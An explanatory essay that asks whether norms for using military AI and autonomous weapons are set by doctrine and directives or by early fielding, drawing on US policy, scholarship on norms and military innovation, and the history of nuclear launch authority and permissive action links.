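# Whether Rules for Using Military AI Are Set by Doctrine or by What Is Fielded First

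## What is a usage norm, and how can one tell what set it?

A usage norm is a shared standard for what counts as an acceptable way to use a weapon or military system. Some usage norms are written in treaties and manuals. Others are habits. For example, the crews of one type of ship do a task a certain way, new crews learn it from them, and after some years nobody remembers anyone deciding on it.

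Artificial intelligence has made the origin of these norms a practical question, because armed forces now have weapons that can find and attack targets without further human input, and software that recommends targets to the people who decide on strikes. Officials could write rules for using these systems, and the forces could follow them. Or units could get the systems first and work out under pressure how to use them, and officials could later write down whatever had become normal. People often call the first route "doctrine", though strictly doctrine is only one of several layers of written rules, and not a strongly binding one.

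### The layers of rules

A soldier or sailor about to use a weapon is subject to all of these layers at once. The speeds are rough.

| Layer | Who writes it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, by treaty and by long custom | Years to decades |
| Policy directive | The defence ministry | Usually years, months if leaders insist |
| Doctrine | Central military staffs and the separate services | Usually years |
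| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders, for one operation | Days, sometimes hours |
| Unit procedures | The units themselves and the schools that train them | Days, or on the spot |
| Default settings | The maker's engineers, or whoever configures the system | One software update |

The law of war applies to every weapon, with or without AI. Its main principles are distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precaution (taking feasible care to avoid civilian harm). New treaty law comes slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, they still have no agreed definition of these weapons.

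A policy directive binds the forces of one country on what they may develop, approve and use. The best-known is US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy at the time, told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense. A president can order a faster update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so directives can evidently change more slowly than leaders order.

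Doctrine is a military's official guidance on how to fight, and it is less binding than outsiders tend to assume. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, US joint doctrine has been "official advice" since January 2019, and the commander's judgment takes priority in all situations. An older Canadian Forces manual describes doctrine as authoritative but requiring judgment. Its rules also allow staffs to issue doctrine before any higher-level policy exists, provided they revise it once the policy arrives.

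Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom a force may shoot in a particular operation. They usually permit less than the law does. For example, a captain who could lawfully fire on an approaching boat may still have orders to wait.

The bottom two layers get the least attention, and for AI they may matter most. According to a 2026 opinion article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026, but its published doctrine does not yet give the standard a commander must meet when software has recommended the target. The author knew of no unit procedure that does so either, and writes that in practice Australians serving with allies work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. This is one author's reading of the public record, and classified guidance may well exist. Still,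 it is easy to believe that a setting chosen by an engineer, which nobody would think to call a rule, takes the place of doctrine.

### Weapons, software and who picks the target

The US definitions are the most convenient available. They depend on what the human does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks the ones it finds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If so, such weapons existed well before the current debate about them.

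An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator watches it and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is a ship's gun that fires by itself on incoming missiles while a sailor watches a screen and can shut the gun off. Writers on the subject often call this having a human "on the loop".

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected (a human "in the loop"). For example, a pilot selects an enemy aircraft, launches a guided missile and turns away while the missile chases the aircraft on its own. Under the directive, a group must be specific, such as "that formation of tanks" rather than "any tank of this model".

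AI targeting software finds, ranks or recommends targets to people who then decide whether to strike. In a scene from the Cove article, an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. Because the software does not fire anything, its status under Directive 3000.09 is unclear. The directive applies to weapon systems, including ones that cue or prioritise targets for their operators, and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore covers a launcher that ranks targets, but may not cover a separate program at headquarters that does the same ranking. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

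These classes describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself, and one machine can move between them. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, which would make it operator-supervised. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. By that account, as Just Security points out, the drone's design and operating procedure together make it a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could operate as an autonomous one.

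The Department of Defense classes homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures to make it likely that only the targets an operator chose are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a unit fires the same missile into a crowded shipping lane without such procedures, the missile is arguably selecting its own target. A weapon's classification under a binding policy can therefore depend on what a unit does, several levels below the officials who set the policy.

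Even a fixed procedure leaves edge cases. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Just Security observes that it is uncertain whether drones hunting the tanks one by one are still attacking the group that a human selected.

### A test with four outcomes

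To find out what set a norm, one can begin with two dates: when a force first used the system in an operation, and when somebody first issued a written rule specific to that system. The rule has to be specific because the law of war is older than every AI system in existence, and counting it would make the rule come first every time. Tests and exercises do not count as use. Then comes the harder part, which is to ask whether practice changed after the rule. There are four outcomes:

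- Rule first and kept: the rule exists before the first use, and units stay within it.
- Rule first and abandoned: the rule exists before the first use, and units drop it once the fighting makes it costly.
- Use first and then codified: units settle into a practice, and the rule writes that practice down.
- Use first and then restrained: units settle into a practice, and the rule makes them change it.

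A small change can move a case from one outcome to another. In an invented example, a navy buys drones that can attack small boats.

- January, year 1: the first twelve drones reach a squadron. On the factory setting, the drone proposes a boat and waits for an operator to approve the attack.
- April, year 1: the squadron makes its first attack in combat, with approval.
- September, year 1: during a mass attack the crews run out of time to approve each boat. They switch to a mode in which the drone attacks unless an operator cancels within ten seconds, and they never switch back.
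- March, year 3: the ministry issues its first directive on the drone. An operator must be able to cancel any attack.

This is use first and then codified, since the squadron had worked that way for eighteen months. Had the directive demanded approval for every boat, and had the following year's logs shown crews back in approval mode, the outcome would be use first and then restrained. Now suppose the ministry had issued that stricter directive a month before the drones arrived. The switch in September would make the case rule first and abandoned, while crews who had stuck to approval through the mass attack would have made it rule first and kept. (A late rule that everyone ignores fits none of the four neatly. Use has set the norm there too, and the document is simply wrong about what happens at sea.)

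Crews also began using the drone's two modes at different times, approval mode in April and cancel mode in September. A directive issued in June would come after the drone's first use but before the first use of cancel mode. Since people are likely to argue about cancel mode, the relevant date is that mode's first use.

That date can be hard to establish for real weapons. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. An outsider cannot easily tell from wreckage which mode a drone was in.

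### Why order in time does not prove cause

In the example of the invented navy, a historian might later find that the ministry's lawyers had sent the manufacturer a draft of the year-3 directive two years before delivery, and that the engineers had added the cancel button to satisfy it. The rule would then have shaped the practice from the beginning, and the published directive would have been the last step in a long plan, even though its date would still make this a case of use first.

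Publication dates can also mislead when they reflect routine administration. Horowitz attributed the timing of the 2023 US directive to the department's bureaucratic timelines, so it would be a mistake to link its January 2023 release to the arrival of a new weapon.

Early documents have the opposite problem. Units may ignore them, or the wording may be so loose that almost any practice complies. The US standard for human involvement in the use of force is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The government has deliberately left "appropriate" without a fixed meaning because, it argues, the right level differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, but compliance with a standard that is so hard to break is weak evidence that it restrained anyone.

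Rule and practice can also agree because something else produced both. Just Security notes that policies limiting autonomy often derive from the weapons' remaining technical limits. If the navy's drone keeps mistaking fishing boats for gunboats, crews will want to approve each attack whether or not the ministry requires it. The rule would seem effective until the software improved and crews no longer had that reason to approve each attack.

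There is better evidence of cause than dates alone, but it is much harder to find. A design requirement that cites a draft rule is strong evidence, and so is a unit giving up something useful soon after a rule takes effect. A comparison can also help if two forces have the same weapon under different rules and go on to use it differently.

### The weapons that never appeared

The historical record mostly covers fielded weapons, which leave battle reports, wreckage, veterans' memoirs and arguments in parliament. A weapon that a rule stopped might leave only a memo in a classified file, or nothing if the engineers knew the rule and never proposed the weapon. The flow chart for the review process in Directive 3000.09 includes the instruction "Do not develop or field the system," but outsiders have little hope of counting the proposals rejected at that step. The Congressional Research Service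 notes that senior US officials have not publicly confirmed even whether the country is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

Overlooking weapons that rules stopped can make use seem to come before rules more often than it does. Suppose engineers propose twenty weapons. Rules stop ten, and forces field the other ten, eight before any specific rule exists and two after. Use comes first in 8 of the 20 cases, or 40 per cent. A historian who finds all ten fielded weapons but only two of the stopped ones will count 8 of 12, or two-thirds.

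Many weapons are dropped because they cost too much or do not work, so a weapon's absence does not show that a rule stopped it. A ministry that cancelled one for those reasons may still claim it acted on principle. Some cases of use without a rule are also missing, because a force can keep them secret. On balance, a rule probably came first in more of the missing cases, since a weapon in use is hard to hide for long, while one that was never built can go unnoticed without any secrecy. A count of known cases is therefore likely to overstate how often use came first, and treaty bans and cancelled programmes with public records deserve more attention than their small number suggests.

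## Why might rules follow weapons, or weapons follow rules?

Scholars of military innovation and scholars of international norms both have theories that bear on this question. The former ask how armed forces come to fight in new ways, and the latter ask how states come to see some conduct as acceptable. Innovation scholars are mostly concerned with winning. A manual on massing tanks for a breakthrough counts as doctrine, but it contains little about whom the tanks may fire on, so theories about the origin of such manuals can be applied to limits on force only with some care.

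### Pressure from above and from below

Armed forces may lose a war if they do not innovate, but they are also large organisations with money, training and careers invested in their present way of working. *Evolving towards military innovation* (Neads, Farrell and Galbreath, 2023) describes the usual explanation of how they innovate anyway, which is that somebody powerful forces the change through.

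Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that the push for new doctrine comes from outside the services. Political leaders who fear a foreign threat impose change on reluctant generals, with help from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians. One of his cases is the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, which tied radar, control rooms and fighters together before the air battles of 1940. If Posen is right, new doctrine comes in bursts when leaders are frightened, and it can easily come before a weapon is first used because that fear can arise before a war starts.

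In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen traced military innovation to an ideological struggle within the officer corps over a new theory of victory. Senior officers win this struggle by building coalitions and controlling promotions, so that young officers who practise the new way of fighting can rise. That could take most of a career, but ideas can develop before the equipment is ready. According to *Transformation and Innovation*, a study of the US services in the 1920s and 1930s, war games at the Naval War College helped to produce carrier doctrine before the Navy had an operational aircraft carrier.

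Adam Grissom reviewed research on military innovation in 2006 and found that its main schools of thought explained change ordered by senior officers or civilians. They did little to explain innovation that began in combat units, although there were many cases. One was the German 88-millimetre gun, which engineers began designing in 1928 to shoot at aircraft. German crews used it against Soviet-built tanks in the Spanish Civil War. In 1937 a German Army review of anti-tank weapons specifically dismissed the gun for this role, but crews kept using it against tanks, and it became one of the most feared anti-tank guns of the Second World War.

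If AI systems follow the same path, units will change their practices during the fighting and headquarters will write the changes down later. But as Neads and colleagues point out, a local practice usually needs formal adoption before it spreads through a whole force. Until then, a practice that is normal in one brigade may be unknown in another.

Neads and colleagues also offer a more gradual account. They interviewed serving Australian Army officers about using AI in command and control, and found that the officers' attitudes came largely from decades of experience with earlier digital systems. A rough consensus about AI was forming before the officers had much AI to use. On this account, a unit's norms for a new system may come mostly from the old one, and may depend little on when the new system arrives.

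### One technology, three sequences

Dima Adamsky's book *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how three countries took up precision warfare from the 1970s onward. Precision warfare combines guided weapons, sensors that find targets far behind the front, and computer networks that link the two. The order of events differed among the three countries, although their technology was similar.

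In the Soviet Union, theory came first. According to Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Soviet forecasters had already identified two revolutions in twentieth-century warfare, from mechanisation and from nuclear weapons and missiles, when they announced a third in the mid-1970s. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, promoted officers who wrote about it. They expected precise conventional strikes and timely detection of targets to approach the effect of tactical nuclear weapons, and the time between detecting a target and destroying it to shrink. In 1983 the General Staff produced its first vision of a future war fought with conventional weapons alone, but Soviet forces never put the full concept into practice. Adamsky was writing with hindsight, but FitzGerald had already found the same argument in Ogarkov's publications in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern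 War* (1986).

The United States built the weapons before it accepted that they would revolutionise warfare. Adamsky's next case, in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, starts in the late 1970s, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was developing guided missiles, stealth aircraft and radar planes to offset the larger Warsaw Pact armies. Most of the defence establishment saw these as better versions of familiar weapons. Washington had access to the Soviet theorists' argument because the CIA was translating their work, yet intelligence analysts forecasting the 1980s concluded that the new technologies would not revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future. The Soviet view gained acceptance only from the late 1980s, when Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon think tank, took up the Soviet writings.

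Israel was the first to use the weapons in battle and the last to develop a concept for them, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of *The Culture of Military Innovation*. The Israelis already had some ideas when they fought that battle, in Lebanon in 1982. A journal review of the book notes that they had read the Soviet military journals, followed American technology and combined the two. Their own theory came afterwards, in fashionable language that few officers understood, and the reviewer calls the results disastrous.

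The historian Azar Gat objects to the American part of this sequence. He argues that the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine and NATO's plan for striking Soviet reinforcements far behind the front both took shape in the 1970s to use the new technology, so Western doctrine and Soviet theory appeared at about the same time. Adamsky finds this persuasive but replies that the weapons and ideas were both still immature, and that the Americans saw the technology as a way to strengthen existing forces, while the Soviets thought it meant a new kind of war.

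That reply may save the claim about theory, but it weakens the case as an example of weapons coming before written guidance. The Army formally released AirLand Battle in 1982, when, by Adamsky's own account, the technology it relied on was still immature. Historians will date the American concept to 1982 or to about 1990, depending on whether they are looking for an official manual or a grand theory of war.

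Adamsky explains the three sequences by national culture, including habits of thought. A sympathetic critic, reviewing the book in the *Sunday Book Review* (2010) on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, found an element of "Russians drive this way, but Americans drive this way" and doubted that the theory could predict anything. The countries' circumstances offer a more mundane explanation. The Soviet Union was behind in microelectronics, so theory was the part it could do well. The United States had the electronics industry, and Israel was at war. Three cases are too few to separate culture from circumstances, but they show that theory, building and use do not follow a fixed order for a given technology.

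### How experience becomes doctrine

The Soviet theorists were unusual in writing so much about weapons they did not have. I. B. Holley, a historian and US Air Force reserve general, thought doctrine normally comes from experience. He became interested in the subject in 1943, when he was a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery and researchers showed that his lessons were wrong.

Holley (2004), in *Technology and Military Doctrine*, divides the writing of doctrine into three phases. Staff officers first collect experience from battles, exercises, tests, war games and foreign armies. They then compare cases, look for the pattern behind the successes, search for cases that contradict it, and circulate a draft for criticism. Finally, they publish the doctrine in a memorable form.

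A force can lose years at any of these points. Holley argues that experience is useful to an institution only if somebody records it, and that people often have reasons not to record it honestly. In his example, British naval gunners at an exercise before King George V kept missing a radio-controlled drone flying at 80 miles an hour. The controller deliberately crashed it into the sea so that the king would not see it pass through the fleet unharmed.

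If Holley is right, doctrine usually follows the weapon, and the delay is shorter in forces that keep honest records. Doctrine can still come before combat, because exercises count as experience. Holley makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because nobody could gather much experience with them and doctrine writers had to extrapolate. AI targeting software does not seem to be another exception, since headquarters staff can practise with it as often as they like.

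Holley also recognised an unofficial doctrine, meaning whatever soldiers believe about how to do the job. He quoted an Army officer who wrote that long expediency is "capable of producing adjustments in doctrine that transcend the written word". Holley wanted better reporting and teaching to close the gap between the manual and practice. Some scholars of norms think standards come from practice.

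### Standards that form in routine work

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) gives the fullest version of that argument.

1. People who design, test, train on and operate a weapon settle on ways of doing things. They judge these by whether they work: whether they are fast and reliable, and whether they keep their own side alive. Bode and Huelss call the resulting standards "procedural norms", as opposed to "fundamental norms" such as human rights, which concern right and wrong.
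2. The practice spreads. Once one force seems to gain an advantage from it, others feel pressure to follow.
3. The practice fills in a vague principle. Governments may all agree that humans should control the use of force, but control could mean studying each target, choosing from a list that a program provides, or having a short time in which to veto the program's choice. What crews actually do becomes the working answer.
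4. What is efficient starts to look right. Sparing a country's own troops, for example, is both useful to commanders and popular with voters. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and targets deemed a threat to the United States.
5. By the time diplomats debate the matter, the practice is the status quo and is harder to challenge.

For autonomous weapons, Bode and Huelss expect the pressure in the first two steps to favour less human involvement. If a person has to approve an attack, the weapon must send its data to that person and wait for an answer. This takes time, and an enemy can jam the link.

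The argument holds that design and testing can set norms, as well as fielding. An engineer who gives the operator ten seconds to cancel an attack may have set a standard without any doctrine, before any unit receives the weapon.

Bode has since looked for such standards in real systems, beginning with a study of automated air defences, written with Tom Watts. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) adds loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find a target) and AI targeting software. Bode concludes that militaries have come to accept a reduced form of human control as appropriate, and that this standard was "not intentional". It emerged over decades from many states' separate decisions about particular machines.

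### Standards that somebody argues for

The older view in norms research is that norms take hold mainly through persuasion. In the best-known model, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998, "norm entrepreneurs" such as campaigners or committed officials try to win over a critical mass of states. Other states then join, partly to avoid standing out, until hardly anyone questions the standard. Later scholars put more weight on continuing disputes about what a norm means, but they still describe norms as shaped by argument.

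On this view, a norm begins with a campaign, which can start before anyone uses the weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, has tried to establish such a norm for autonomous weapons. Bode and Huelss report that 22 states had called for a pre-emptive ban by November 2017. None of them was a major developer of the technology. Even after states agree on a rule, their armed forces may drop it once they are fighting, a problem Jeffrey Legro examined in his research on the Second World War.

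Bode and Huelss argue that studies of persuasion start too late. Research on nuclear and chemical weapons, for instance, concentrates on the public debate after these weapons had been used and neglects how some ways of using them first came to seem appropriate. The criticism is fair, but the nuclear case also challenges their own account. The United States used two atomic bombs in 1945, and nuclear attack did not become a normal way to fight. Bode and Huelss could answer that two attacks in four days do not amount to routine use. Landmines are a harder case for them, because armies used mines routinely for decades and many states still agreed to ban them.

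The two views can therefore agree that practice often comes first. They differ over how much a later argument can still change.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to time rules well. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

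Suppose an army is about to install targeting software that gives an officer thirty seconds to review each recommended target. Before delivery, a programmer could extend the limit to two minutes with an afternoon's work, but nobody knows yet how officers will behave under pressure. Five years later, the army learns from the logs that they approve almost every target. By then it has cut the number of reviewing officers and planned its artillery around thirty-second reviews. Changing the software would still take only an afternoon, but the army would also have to find more officers or accept fewer strikes.

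In an interview for the European Research Council, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode says that developers need to work out how a human can understand and question an AI system's output while they are designing and testing it, because there are limits to what anyone can change once the system is in use.

The Collingridge dilemma suggests what is likely to go wrong when rules come before weapons and when they come after, but it does not predict which will come first. People who write rules early are guessing, so they may write something vague or restrict the wrong feature, which gives units reason to ignore the rule. People who write them late know more but will be tempted to approve what already exists. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct because he doubted that anyone could forecast their effects well enough. Software should make correction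 easier, since one update can change a whole fleet, but the crews would still have to be retrained and the reviewing officers hired back.

### A norm or just a habit?

A widespread practice is a norm only if there is also some sense that people ought to follow it. Bode and Huelss write that practices turn into procedural norms when they become widespread, but this is too loose because it would include habits. Most soldiers lace their boots in much the same way, and nobody considers that a standard of acceptable conduct. In the earlier example of the invented navy, the crews stopped approving each drone attack and instead cancelled only the unwanted ones. Suppose one crew goes back to approving each attack. If the squadron commander reprimands that crew for being slow, cancelling has become a norm, but if nobody minds, it was only a habit.

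Bode and Huelss answer part of this objection by deliberately setting a low standard for what counts as a norm. International lawyers treat a practice as customary law only if it is widespread among states and the states believe that the law requires or allows it. Bode and Huelss concede that American drone strikes met neither condition, but argue that the strikes still created a status quo that others find hard to challenge. In Ruigrok's interview, Bode adds that a norm can be unwritten and need not have everyone's approval. Slavery was once a norm in that sense. These replies show that a norm need not be law or morally acceptable, but they don't explain how to tell a norm from a habit.

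Better evidence comes from CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a progress report on Bode's EU-funded AutoNorms project covering August 2023 to January 2025. According to the report, some states that took part in the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons ignored their existing automated weapons, some said these were irrelevant because they had human operators, and some held them up as "best practices". A government that calls its routine a best practice is saying that others ought to follow it, whereas a habit alone implies no such obligation. Silence is much weaker evidence, since a government may just want to keep its weapons secret.

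It is also hard to say what would prove the theory wrong. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that some procedural norms work against autonomy because armed forces are built around control, and that the US military has cancelled autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. This concession is sensible, but it makes the theory compatible with both a force that adopts autonomy and one that rejects it. They reply that the overall trend is towards autonomy, and they present the 2018 article as the outline of a research programme. They also write that practice will shape what counts as appropriate whether or not states agree on a ban, which would mean that even a successful ban would not count against the theory.

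Signs that a rule caused a practice should still count against the theory. Examples include a design requirement that cites the rule and a force that gives up something useful to comply. It should also count against the theory if crews drop a practice as soon as better equipment allows, since that would suggest they never saw it as a standard.

One such finding could be a fluke, but similar findings for most of the weapons researchers examined would be strong evidence against the theory.

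The evidence collected so far is not well suited to these tests. Secrecy keeps Bode's team away from most military sites, so it relies on UN meetings, confidential conversations, manufacturers' brochures and accident reports. Bode tells Ruigrok that people talk more openly after accidents, and she learned a good deal about air defence from friendly-fire incidents. But because the record is most detailed where something went wrong, it will probably make human control look worse than it usually is. Bode notes that most public reporting on AI targeting software covers a few cases, chiefly the American Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. She considers them representative, though three is a small number to generalise from.

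Bode's claim about timing is better supported than her claim about cause. States had automated weapons in service for decades before they began discussing autonomous ones at the United Nations, and that is true however "norm" is defined. It is less clear whether those decades settled what the norm would be, and Bode does not write as if they did. She urges governments to spell out what each human in the process is there to achieve and to decide explicitly how much control is enough. That advice makes sense only if practice sets the norm by default and officials can still choose to change it.

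## Which weapons were used first and given rules later?

The United States used both nuclear weapons and armed drones in war before it had specific rules for them. In both cases, the delay is hard to express as a single number because the rules came in stages, each covering a different practice.

### The bomb and the president

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of American launch authority, shows that President Harry Truman had little to do with the order to drop the atomic bomb. On 25 April 1945, thirteen days into his presidency, he read a memo from General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, saying that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". On 25 July the Army told General Carl Spaatz, the air commander, to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. The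 secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, had approved the text. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

The order to use the atomic bomb, written before Hiroshima, set no standard for when an attack would be acceptable. The first limit came on 10 August 1945, four days after Hiroshima and one day after Nagasaki. Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready in about a week, and Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which probably made the decision easier.

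A 1946 law then gave custody of the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces kept asking for them back, and in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off, and civilian custody guarded against unauthorized use.

The formal policy followed on 16 September 1948, three years and one month after Hiroshima, when the government adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. Under those conclusions, the military had to be ready to use atomic weapons and plan for their use, the president would decide whether to use them, and nobody should decide in advance whether, when or in what circumstances that would happen. NSC-30 argued that deciding before anyone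 knew what the war looked like "could invite disaster", and that the Soviets might be tempted to attack if they heard of any American doubts.

NSC-30 therefore wrote down an arrangement that had existed since Marshall's note. It settled only who would decide on nuclear use. Knight-Boyle cites the historian David Rosenberg's judgement that the council's policies placed virtually no limits on nuclear use until 1974.

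### Planning to use it

*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Pentagon, found "astonishingly little planning" in the early years for how the United States might use the atomic bomb, so there was not much of a plan for rules to restrain. The country had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. By Truman's last year in office it had 720, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020).

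Doctrine for nuclear weapons developed under Dwight Eisenhower, after the weapons were already in service, and it favoured using them. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes a strategy, approved in 1953, of answering all but the most minor aggression with nuclear weapons. In 1956 NATO told its supreme commander to count on using tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war in Europe.

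Eisenhower also delegated some of the authority Truman had kept. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time. He wanted forces to be able to respond quickly because warning was poor and orders travelled slowly. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

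Kennedy still left the instructions in place. One set of standing orders, in force from 1957, provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if China was not involved. Lyndon Johnson had the orders rewritten in October 1968, and the last known advance authority, held by the North American air defence commander, ended in 1992. Knight-Boyle attributes these changes to better communications and early warning, as well as second thoughts about the risk.

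### Locks for weapons already in Europe

By 1960, many of the American nuclear weapons in Europe were intended for allied aircraft and missiles. American law barred foreign governments from possessing them, and in 1958 the Pentagon had assured Congress that it would store the nuclear components apart from the planes. In January 1960, NATO's supreme commander nevertheless decided to put allied strike aircraft on quick alert with complete weapons aboard, and the procedure took effect that July.

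Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases at the end of the year. At one airfield they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of a nuclear-armed plane, with an eighteen-year-old sentry carrying a carbine as the only sign of American control. Chet Holifield, who led the tour, told a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962) that it was "just a token custody on our part". Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, suggested a coded lock. Kennedy and Bundy halted further deliveries to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

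Kennedy signed the order, NSAM 160, on 6 June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that explains the equipment. There were two main kinds:

- Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. In an early version, two custodians connected a decoder by cable and each entered two digits of a four-digit code. Small gears inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock it.
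- Bombs that were hard to refit would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb could not work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells, would sit in safes that could destroy their contents.

These devices, which became known as permissive action links, were meant to stop a deranged individual, satisfy the law on American control, and prevent unauthorised firing by American or allied troops in a crisis. Wiesner did not think the available equipment could reliably stop a group that seized a weapon and had time to work on it.

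He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer standing next to the weapon. If that officer held it, the unit would be as ready to fire as before. Depending on who had the code, the lock could move the decision up to the president or leave it with the officer. Much the same is true of limits built into AI software, whose effect depends on who can remove them.

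Engineering explains little of the delay. Holifield recalled that the laboratories had promised a device "quite quickly" once somebody asked. Nobody had needed one while civilians held a few bombs at a few sites. That arrangement broke down as the stockpile grew and spread overseas, and by 1959 the Pentagon had full custody of the dispersed weapons. The order for locks came almost seventeen years after Hiroshima but, quickly by government standards, only 23 months after allied planes went on alert with live weapons in July 1960.

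The armed services disliked the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready, and they preferred readiness. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, accepted that locks had a use where allies might get hold of a weapon, but told the committee in September 1962 that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device rushed into service. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons they could not fire. The objection was serious because the inspectors had found one base relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander. By then the committee was uneasy too, because it had wanted locks against theft and sabotage in allied countries, and Kennedy's order also covered weapons that never left American hands.

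Installation went slowly. Wiesner's memo gave August 1964 as the estimated completion date for Europe, but in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO allies, the defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks. The Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles in 1963, and the missile submarines did not all have a comparable device until 1997. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros for years after the locks arrived, which would have met the requirement for locks while defeating its purpose. The Air Force has denied that it did so.

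### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If norms came from doctrine or routine, twenty years of plans, deployments and alert duty should have made nuclear attack a normal option. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition developed despite the planning. It came largely from outside the armed forces, through public horror at the bomb, anti-nuclear campaigns and pressure from non-nuclear states at the United Nations. Some leaders, including Truman, also came to feel that nuclear attack was wrong.

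Some of Tannenwald's best evidence for a taboo on atomic weapons comes from officials who wanted to get rid of it. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. They were still losing the argument in 1960, when Holifield complained to the House about a "constant campaign" to pass the bomb off as just another weapon. Tannenwald also compares American decisions in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Leaders had few qualms about using the bomb in 1945. In Korea they considered using it but worried about how the world would react. By 1991 they hardly treated it as an option, even though Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

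If she is right, norms can come from doctrine, from fielding, or from moral argument among people who neither write the manuals nor operate the weapons. This is close to the older view in norms research, in which campaigners persuade governments. Here the persuasion succeeded when thousands of the weapons were already in service.

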